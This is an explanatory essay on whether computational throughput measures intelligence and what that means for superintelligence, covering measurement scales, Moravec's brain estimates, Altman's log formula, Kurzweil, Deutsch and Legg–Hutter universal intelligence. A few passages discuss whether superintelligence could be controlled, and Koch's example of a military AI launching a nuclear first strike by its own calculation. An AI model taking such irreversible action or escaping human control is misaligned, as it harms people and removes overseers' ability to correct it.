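# Whether computational throughput measures intelligence, and what that implies about superintelligence

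## Computation, intelligence and ranking: the terms of the question

Computational throughput is the number of elementary steps that a brain, machine or other process performs each second. Intelligence has no agreed definition, but most uses of the word concern how well an agent (anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) learns, reasons and solves problems. Engineers can count a chip's steps fairly precisely, but nobody can measure intelligence comparably well, which makes throughput a tempting proxy. Forecasts of superintelligence, roughly an intellect far beyond the human, depend heavily on how good a proxy it is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, splits the forecasting problem into two questions: how much computation will be available and when, and how that computation will translate into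 capabilities. It finds the second much harder to answer.

Discussions of this topic often conflate three questions: whether the amount of computation measures intelligence, whether intelligence has a single scale, and whether the agent at the top of such a scale would escape human control. Someone can say yes to one of these and no to the others, with one partial exception, but showing this requires defining some terms.

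### Counting computation

An operation is one elementary step of a computation. A shopper who adds up a bill on paper performs one each time she adds two digits. The elementary step depends on what is doing the computing. It could be an arithmetic step in a chip, a signal between two nerve cells or a reaction between two molecules, and these are not obviously the same unit. For AI the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Calculating the price of 1.2 kilograms of apples at 3.75 a kilogram takes one FLOP.

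Throughput is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and total computation is that rate summed over time. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Someone who says that one system "has more compute" than another may mean either quantity, and the two can give opposite rankings. For example, a machine that runs for a year performs more operations than a machine a hundred times as fast performs in a day.

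The total computation behind an AI model has two parts. Training compute is the computation used to produce the model, and inference compute is the computation the model uses each time it runs. Training compute is like a doctor's years of medical school, and inference compute is like her ten minutes with a patient. Inference compute varies, since many current models can use more of it on a hard problem by working through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training compute alone is therefore not enough to determine how much computation went into a particular answer.

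Effective compute reflects better algorithms as well as more operations, so it can rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in operations. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: about 1.5 for computation per dollar of hardware, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten while warning that the true rate could be well above or below it. Only the first two factors increase the number of operations, and together they multiply it by about 3.75 a year. Evidence that ability follows effective compute is therefore weaker evidence that it follows the number of operations.

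Philosophers have long distinguished speed from intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, whether or not a "speed explosion" accompanies it. The argument Chalmers sets out for a speed explosion starts from the regular doubling of computer processing speed, which is a trend in throughput. Wilks (2019) notes that very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. Speed alone is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, though how much speed an intelligent system needs remains an open question.

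### What a measure has to do

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, a definition adapted from the physicist N. R. Campbell. Stevens, a psychologist, wrote the paper after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members disagreed mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens proposed sorting scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

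An ordinal scale gives only an order. The hardness of minerals is a classic example. The scores can be changed in any way that preserves their order, so three agents with scores of 1, 2 and 4 could just as well have 1, 4 and 16.

An interval scale also has equal steps, so the gap between 10 and 20 is the same size as the gap between 20 and 30. One can multiply every score by a positive constant and add another constant (x′ = ax + b), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

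A ratio scale also has a true zero, and multiplication by a constant (x′ = ax) is the only transformation that preserves the scale. Length, weight and counting are examples. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

Computation can be measured on a ratio scale, because operations can be counted once the unit is fixed. It is not clear that intelligence can be. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales, but with a question mark.

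The claim that computation measures intelligence could mean at least three things: that whichever agent performs more operations is more intelligent, that equal increases in computation bring equal increases in intelligence, or that doubling computation doubles intelligence. Evidence for the ranking claim gives little support to the doubling claim, yet writers on superintelligence sometimes use language that requires the doubling claim. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the hypothesis that self-improving agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which makes sense only on a ratio scale.

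The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to Stevens's scheme in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They argue that its current use fails to answer the criticisms it first received and ignores decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens himself was fairly relaxed about the much-disputed question of which statistics a researcher may apply to which data. He thought that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal scores, but he allowed that doing so often leads to fruitful results. Even so, anyone who calls one agent ten times as intelligent as another has to explain what quantity is ten times as large.

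### Total and partial orders

Even an ordinal scale assumes that any two things can be compared, so that for any agents *a* and *b*, either *a* ranks at least as high as *b* or *b* ranks at least as high as *a*. Mathematicians call such a ranking a total order. Finishing times in a race, for example, give a total order of the runners. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked.

Suppose three agents each attempt ten algebra problems and ten translations. Agent A gets nine algebra problems and four translations right, B gets six and eight, and C gets four and three. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every kind of task and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so dominance gives only a partial order. Adding up weighted scores gives a total order, but whether A or B comes first depends on the weights. With equal weights,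 B leads A by 14 to 13, and if algebra counts double, A leads B by 22 to 20. C comes last under any positive weights.

Someone who thinks intelligence has a single scale must either show that agents like A and B are rare, because abilities rise together, or give a reason for preferring one set of weights. Psychologists who study the general factor, the single statistical dimension that best accounts for the correlations among people's test scores, supply evidence that abilities rise together. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the second approach when they proposed universal intelligence, a measure that sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

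### Superintelligence and the apex agent

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic early statement of the idea of superintelligence. In it, the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He did not define the machine by its throughput, though he thought it would probably need to work in parallel on a vast scale, as a brain does. He also allowed that the brain might perform far more operations per second than a computer with reliable components would need. He remarked that some whales might be ultraintelligent, based on an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons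 as people.

The usual definition of superintelligence now comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier version, which Bostrom posted to a mailing list in *FAQ* (1998), lists general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills among the fields it covers. It explicitly leaves open how a superintelligence is built, so a digital computer, a network of computers or an augmented human brain would all qualify.

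Good and Bostrom compare the machine with people field by field. Their definitions come close to dominance and don't require a count of operations or a single scale. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the comparison more exact by requiring performance in every cognitive domain to be either far better than any human's or the best possible. The second option covers games such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could not beat a competent person within the rules.

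Writers differ on whom a machine must surpass to count as superintelligent. Good's standard is the cleverest individual. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher standard for what they call artificial superintelligence, which must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster. More operations per second would help with speed and with running more members of a collective, but it is much less clear whether they would improve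 quality.

None of these definitions makes a superintelligence the most intelligent of all agents. "Apex agent" is a convenient label for that agent, though not an established technical term. It can mean the highest existing agent, which is the most intelligent at a given time, or the highest possible agent, which is the most intelligent there could be. A superintelligence might be neither, because a more intelligent one could exist alongside it. Arbital adds that superintelligences would still be bounded, since they would presumably not be infinitely smart or fast and could not bring about every outcome.

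If intelligence puts agents in a total order, some agent is the most intelligent at any given time, ties aside. If the order is only partial, there may be no most intelligent agent. In the example above, nobody surpasses A or B, but neither is the most intelligent because the two can't be ranked against each other. The same may be true of people and AI models today, since Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

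Even a total order of agents may have no highest possible agent, just as there is no largest whole number. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the highest agent in theory is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and it scores highest only on average, so other agents can get more reward in particular environments.

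### How the answers combine

The partial exception concerns computation and the single scale. An amount of computation is one number, so anyone who thinks it measures intelligence as a whole has already accepted a single scale. One could instead hold that computation measures ability only within each field, so that more computation on chess marks the better chess player and more on translation the better translator, with no common scale for comparing the two. This view accepts computation as a measure but rejects the single scale. The reverse combination is easier to find, because universal intelligence ranks all agents by the reward they earn without counting their operations. Genewein and colleagues do expect the score to rise in principle with more computation, given the right algorithms, but that would make computation a cause of a higher score, not necessarily a measure of intelligence.

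Whether people could control a superintelligent machine is also a separate question. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition concerns how the machine is disposed to behave, and two equally intelligent machines could differ in that. The publisher's description of Bostrom's book compares humankind under a machine superintelligence to the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. It also notes that people have the advantage of the first move, so rank alone does not determine the outcome.

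An agent doesn't have to be at the top to be dangerous. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, argued that the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals, not on how smart it is. One of his examples is a narrow military AI connected to nuclear missiles, which might launch a first strike because it calculates that more people on its own side would die if it waited. Someone who rejects the single scale can also worry about such a system, or about an agent that is better than people at planning and persuasion but worse at other things. A superintelligence could in principle run on any hardware, so one that needed little computation might be as hard to control as one that needed a great deal.

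Four views of intelligence differ on the role of computation and on whether a single scale can measure intelligence. On one view, an agent that performs more operations is, other things equal, more intelligent. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success across many environments, however the agent achieves it. Others equate intelligence with efficiency, meaning how little experience or computation an agent needs to reach a given level of skill. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many abilities and that no single quantity can replace them.

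## The view that intelligence depends on the amount of computation

The claim that intelligence depends on computation has three versions. In the weakest, computation is necessary for intelligence, so no program could do what a human mind does below some number of operations per second. In a stronger version, intelligence rises predictably with computation, so anyone who can forecast computation can forecast intelligence. In the strongest, the two are the same thing, so a machine with twice the computation is twice as intelligent. Fast calculators that nobody considers intelligent are a serious problem for the strongest version but not for the weakest, because computation can be necessary for intelligence without being sufficient.

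### Computation as a necessary condition

The best-known estimate of how much computation a human mind needs comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Ten times a second, the retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or movement. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach that speed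 before 2030.

The step from the retina to the whole brain is the weak one, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). It assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, and that programs as efficient as the ones for vision exist for everything else people do. The estimate also depends on the choice to scale by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by the number of neurons and got a tenth of the later figure. With the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the same method gives a hundredth of the later figure.

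Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and a general-purpose computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess alone, Deep Blue therefore matched a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. However, he gave no independent evidence for that fraction, and with a different fraction the same match would have supported a different estimate.

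The history of AI research better supports the idea that some minimum of computation is necessary. Moravec reports that computers became vastly more powerful for their price between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories bought cheaper and cheaper ones, so their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During that time, machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 to follow complex grey patches, 100 to follow a road, and 1,000 for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.

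The programs changed along with the hardware, though. At 1 MIPS, programmers got the best results by handcrafting every step, but at 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples did better. Moravec treats this shift as a benefit of faster hardware, which is reasonable because learning takes a lot of computation, but his history doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hardware and how much from the programs.

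These figures also make it hard to tell speed from ability. Moravec estimates that finding objects in a cluttered bin takes 10,000 MIPS, because programs had already done it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. The slower machines could do the task, and a thousand times the throughput would cut the time to about four seconds. That difference determines whether a robot can keep up with an assembly line, but it may only affect how long someone waits for a program to find a mathematical proof.

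### Predictable gains from more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. His explanation is mostly economic. The cost of computation falls exponentially, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, names search and learning as the main methods of this kind.

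Progress in computer chess fits this view. Moravec attributes forty years of improvement to a few good ideas, some careful tuning and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

Sutton's lesson is about which research methods work best, and it doesn't imply that more computation improves every program. A program that only adds numbers will add them faster on a better chip, but it won't be able to play chess. Sutton specifically recommends methods that can use more computation, and someone still has to find them.

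Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He lists these resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, so his claim is not about computation alone. He adds that one can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains.

A logarithm to base ten counts how many times one has to multiply by ten to reach a number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 10,000 is 4. On Altman's formula, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain in intelligence. To turn this into a score, one has to choose a baseline. Suppose, to keep things simple, that computation is the only resource. Let C be the total computation behind a model and C₀ the baseline, and let the score be log₁₀(C/C₀). The scores of two models, one with 10²²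 FLOP behind it and one with 10²⁴, then depend on the baseline:

| Baseline C₀ | Score at 10²² FLOP | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10²¹ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The larger model scores higher with every baseline, and the difference stays at 2, but the larger model is "twice as intelligent" only if the baseline is 10²⁰. The formula gives no reason to prefer that baseline. In Stevens's terms, the score is on an interval scale, so the ratio has no meaning. Even the steps are equal only by definition, because the formula counts every tenfold increase as one unit. Whether the step from 10²² to 10²³ improves a model as much as the next step does depends on what models can do, which the formula doesn't measure.

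Altman also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His example is the price per token (a word or part of a word), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the fall probably has other causes, such as better methods or lower profit margins. To the extent that better methods explain the fall, a newer model can be more intelligent than an older one that used the same resources.

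Altman's third observation is that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so despite the logarithmic relationship he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The case for spending ten times as much on each new step depends on this claim, but he gives no figures for it. In later posts he sometimes writes as if computation alone could produce results. In September 2025 he suggested that 10 gigawatts of compute might be enough to work out how to cure cancer, or to provide a tutor for every student on earth. But he had also credited "hard-won" scientific insights with making models such as GPT-4 possible, which is closer to Sutton's lesson.

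### Computation as intelligence itself

The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to treating computation and intelligence as one quantity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that the Singularity, his name for a profound transformation in human capability, will come in 2045. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

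Kurzweil's figure of a billion comes from a calculation about hardware, which the forecasting group AI Impacts summarises in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that the human race has 10¹⁰ brains, which makes 10²⁶ in all. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends $10¹² a year on computation, which is 10⁹ times $1,000, it buys 10⁹ times humanity's throughput.

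Kurzweil's forecast for the hardware relies on a feedback loop, which he sets out in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to the book. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that knowledge improves computers (V = c₁W) and that computers help to produce knowledge (dW/dt = c₂V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. He then assumes that the resources people devote to computation, N, also grow exponentially and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The growth rate then increases exponentially too. The model has no variable for intelligence, which Kurzweil brings in only afterwards, when he compares the resulting computing power with the throughput of brains.

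In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of one of Kurzweil's earlier books asked why more computing power should automatically produce more intelligence. As the reviewer understood him, Kurzweil answers that intelligence consists in finding the right formulas, combining them well and applying them. More computation would let a machine apply its formulas more often, but would not supply them. Kurzweil seems to accept this when he divides the task into hardware and software and says the controversy has moved to the algorithms. He expected researchers to learn these from the brain by the mid-2020s. He therefore treats computation as a necessary condition when he explains how machines will become intelligent, but uses it to measure intelligence when he predicts how intelligent they will be.

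Kurzweil's billionfold figure is also incompatible with Altman's logarithm, if the logarithm applies to people too. On a base-ten logarithmic score, a system with a billion times humanity's computation scores nine points more than humanity. If humanity scores 26, the system scores 35, about a third more. If humanity scores 1, the system scores 10, ten times as much.

Moravec's more careful measure rates an animal, a person or a special-purpose machine by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate it. Wasted operations therefore don't raise the rating. But the rating consists of two numbers, speed in MIPS and memory in megabytes, so it can't rank two agents when one has more speed and the other has more memory. Moravec gets close to a single scale by observing that computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS and that the human brain seems to have a similar ratio. He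 allows for exceptions such as flying insects, which may have proportionally more speed than memory, and speculates that plants may remember much but process it slowly.

One of Moravec's own examples shows that a computer can do what people call intelligent work with relatively little computation. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. By Moravec's conversion, a housefly's brain is equivalent to about 100 MIPS, twice the speed of that computer. The proof took about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which by his estimate a human brain performs in a second and a half.

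Moravec can explain this because he thinks evolution shaped human brains for perception and movement and left them very inefficient at formal reasoning. In 2000 he remarked that if someone rewired a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, its owner could outcompute early computers a millionfold. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that ability depends on how a system organises its computation as well as on how much it has.

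### Clock speed and throughput

Some comparisons of human and machine thought use the speed of single components instead of the number of operations. One appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person (10⁹ ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100). Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison to illustrate what is physically possible, not to describe present AI models.

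*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why present models think much more slowly than their chips' clock speeds might suggest. The clocks tick about a billion times a second. But a language model works mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers, and each multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip if the chip is to work efficiently. A typical model has about 100 layers with two multiplications each, and these have to happen in sequence. One token therefore takes about 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which is 20 million ticks. At that rate a model produces 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. The chip can work on many requests in the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single chain of thought.

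These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and newer chips may well do better. A commenter on the post adds that the machine's advantage depends greatly on the task. A language model at this speed writes perhaps twenty times as fast as a person types, but a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person.

The post recommends comparing amounts of computation instead. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 8 billion people together do 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If all the world's AI systems performed orders of magnitude more operations than that, there would be a good case that AI cognition had become faster than human cognition in an important sense. Kurzweil's figure for the human race is about twelve times as high, mainly because he assumes ten times as much computation per brain. The post also puts Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that costs far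 more than $1,000, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy ten times that by 2020 in one account and by about 2023 in another. He seems to have been too optimistic, if his "calculations" are comparable to FLOP.

Throughput is a better basis for comparison than clock speed because it includes work done in parallel, which is how both brains and AI chips do most of their work. But what a computer gains from more throughput depends on the problem. With a thousand times the throughput, it can calculate a thousand times as many square roots in an hour. If it has to check every possible combination of items on a list, the work doubles with each added item, so it can handle only about ten more items (2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand). In a game where each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten, it can look three moves further ahead. These are different gains, and we can't tell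 from the number of operations which of them is the gain in intelligence.

### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any mind that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a superintelligence could not have a higher kind of thought than ours, and minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge.

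Deutsch's argument relies on the idea of a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory, and so is a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. Deutsch adds a claim about physics, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. Human brains, alien brains and the hardware of a superintelligence are all physical objects, so a universal computer could do whatever they do, and a superintelligence could not belong to a more powerful class of machine.

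Deutsch argues that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. This process has no fixed subject matter, so he sees no point at which it would have to stop, and he calls minds capable of it universal explainers. On this view, a superintelligence could not understand anything that people never could. Anything it understood would have an explanation, and a person could work through that explanation step by step, given enough time and background knowledge, using notes and computers where her own memory and speed fell short. Deutsch compares believing in truths forever beyond human understanding to believing in the supernatural.

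On this view, a superintelligence would have thoughts of human quality, but it would think faster and keep more in mind at once. People could gain the same advantages by adding hardware to their brains.

The step from computers to minds is open to question. A laptop that runs only a calculator is a universal computer, but it explains nothing, so universal hardware is not enough. The argument also depends on the claim that people already run a program that can reach every explanation. The success of science makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because past discoveries can't rule out explanations that people would never find.

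Deutsch's argument also gives less support to the view that computation is intelligence than it seems to. He doesn't think more hardware would turn today's programs into minds, and has argued that researchers instead need to understand how people create explanations. Knowledge is also one of his three differences, and it can outweigh the other two. Suppose two people try to guess an eight-digit code at one guess a second. The first tries every number and may need more than three years. The second realises the code is probably a date from the last century and needs about ten hours at most. They have the same speed and memory, but the second is thousands of times more effective because she knows where to look. If knowledge includes knowing how to think well, a large difference in knowledge may be hard to distinguish from a difference in the quality of thought.

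### Possible in principle and possible in practice

Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence helps show where the disagreement lies. A speed superintelligence fits Deutsch's description exactly. A collective one fits it in part, because adding members and organising them better can both improve a collective, but only the extra members add computation. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between speed and collective superintelligence with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times the normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people at normal speed would do only a bit better than one, even though their total throughput would match the faster worker's.

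Science may be an example of a group that gains little from extra members. A participant in the guide's discussion used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The participant had not put the analysis online, so the estimate deserves caution, but under either explanation results did not grow in proportion to the number of scientists.

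Deutsch and Bostrom disagree most about quality superintelligence. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. Deutsch can reject the comparison with animals, because he thinks they don't create explanations. The comparison between people is harder for him to dismiss, because someone who can't recognise faces may identify a friend by comparing features one at a time, but she can't do that for everyone in a crowded room.

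Bostrom's definition requires only that people can't do the tasks in practice, which is compatible with Deutsch's claims about what they can do in principle. Moravec's figures show how far apart the two can be. He estimates that people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. At that rate, a person would need more than three million years to work by hand through one second of a program running at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. She could understand each step, but she would finish far too late to respond to the machine. On Deutsch's view she could use a computer too, so how far she fell behind would depend on the hardware and knowledge available to her.

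Bostrom's position is closer to Deutsch's in the long run than it first appears. He distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do through systems it creates. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but each could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A fast enough mind of human quality might use its extra time to design a better kind of mind. More computation would then eventually bring higher quality, provided the fast mind could already do the research.

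## The view that intelligence is success across many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, took this ability as their common core, and turned it into a formula that gives any agent a single score. Two machines that do equally well at every task would get the same score, even if one performs a thousand times as many operations as the other. Equating intelligence with computation would instead make the machine that performs more operations the more intelligent one.

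### Agents, environments and rewards

The formula treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins, worth a dollar in total, if she is right. The player is the agent, her guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes her guess.

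An agent's only goal in this framework is to collect reward, as in animal training. A trainer rewards a dog for doing a trick because the dog can't understand an explanation in words. Since each environment rewards different things, this one goal covers games, puzzles and most other tasks.

An agent's score also depends on how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, which builds a time preference into each environment. An agent's result in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there. The environments must also be computable, meaning that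 a computer could simulate them, including any element of chance. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics violates this condition.

### More weight for simpler environments

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. Only a preference for simplicity makes 10 the better answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that have this preference.

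They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop can print them. A long random string has a high K because it contains no pattern for a program to exploit. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, which is called the reference machine. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is the sum, over all these environments μ, of weight times expected reward:

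Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

As a toy case, suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits, and two agents to compare.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.525 | 0.4 |

Agent A scores ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.2 + ⅛ × 0.2 = 0.525. It ranks above B, even though B does far better in two of the three environments, because A succeeds in the simplest environment, which has the most weight.

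The formula doesn't include the agent's own computation. It treats the agent only as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations, rewards and actions. The agent could be a program or a person pressing keys. Even K measures only the length of the environment's program, not its running time.

High throughput does not guarantee a high score. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, though a fast chess machine, would score below a very simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one. Chess has a small weight in the score, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in other environments, while the simple program can exploit basic patterns in a great many.

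More computation can still help an agent score well. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. Once at the top, it slides down and earns sixteen times the resting reward. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs. Looking further ahead usually takes more operations, but the agent's score depends only on the reward it earns.

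Some definitions require an intelligent agent to work within limited resources. Legg and Hutter consider this "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, disagrees. Universal intelligence does reward one kind of efficiency, though, because an agent that needs many rounds to learn misses rewards it could have earned during those rounds.

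### AIXI and the cost of approaching it

AIXI, the agent that scores highest on this measure, first treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it adjusts the weights to favour the hypotheses that predicted what it saw. It then considers every possible future under each hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its top score follows almost by definition, because it maximises the same weighted average that the measure calculates.

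AIXI cannot be run because no program can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces a given result, one has to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Even if K were known, considering all possible futures would take far too long.

Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which he describes in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most time t per round. Before it starts, it searches for proofs that particular programs don't overestimate their future reward. In each round it then runs the programs with such proofs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Since there are about 2^l programs to run, each round takes time proportional to 2^l × t. The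 time needed for the proof search grows exponentially with the maximum proof length.

If each program is limited to 100 bits (about twelve characters of text) and one second, a single round would take around 10³⁰ seconds on one computer, more than a trillion times the age of the universe. So although the definition ignores computation, its ideal agent needs an infinite amount of it, and no one could run the bounded version with programs of any useful length.

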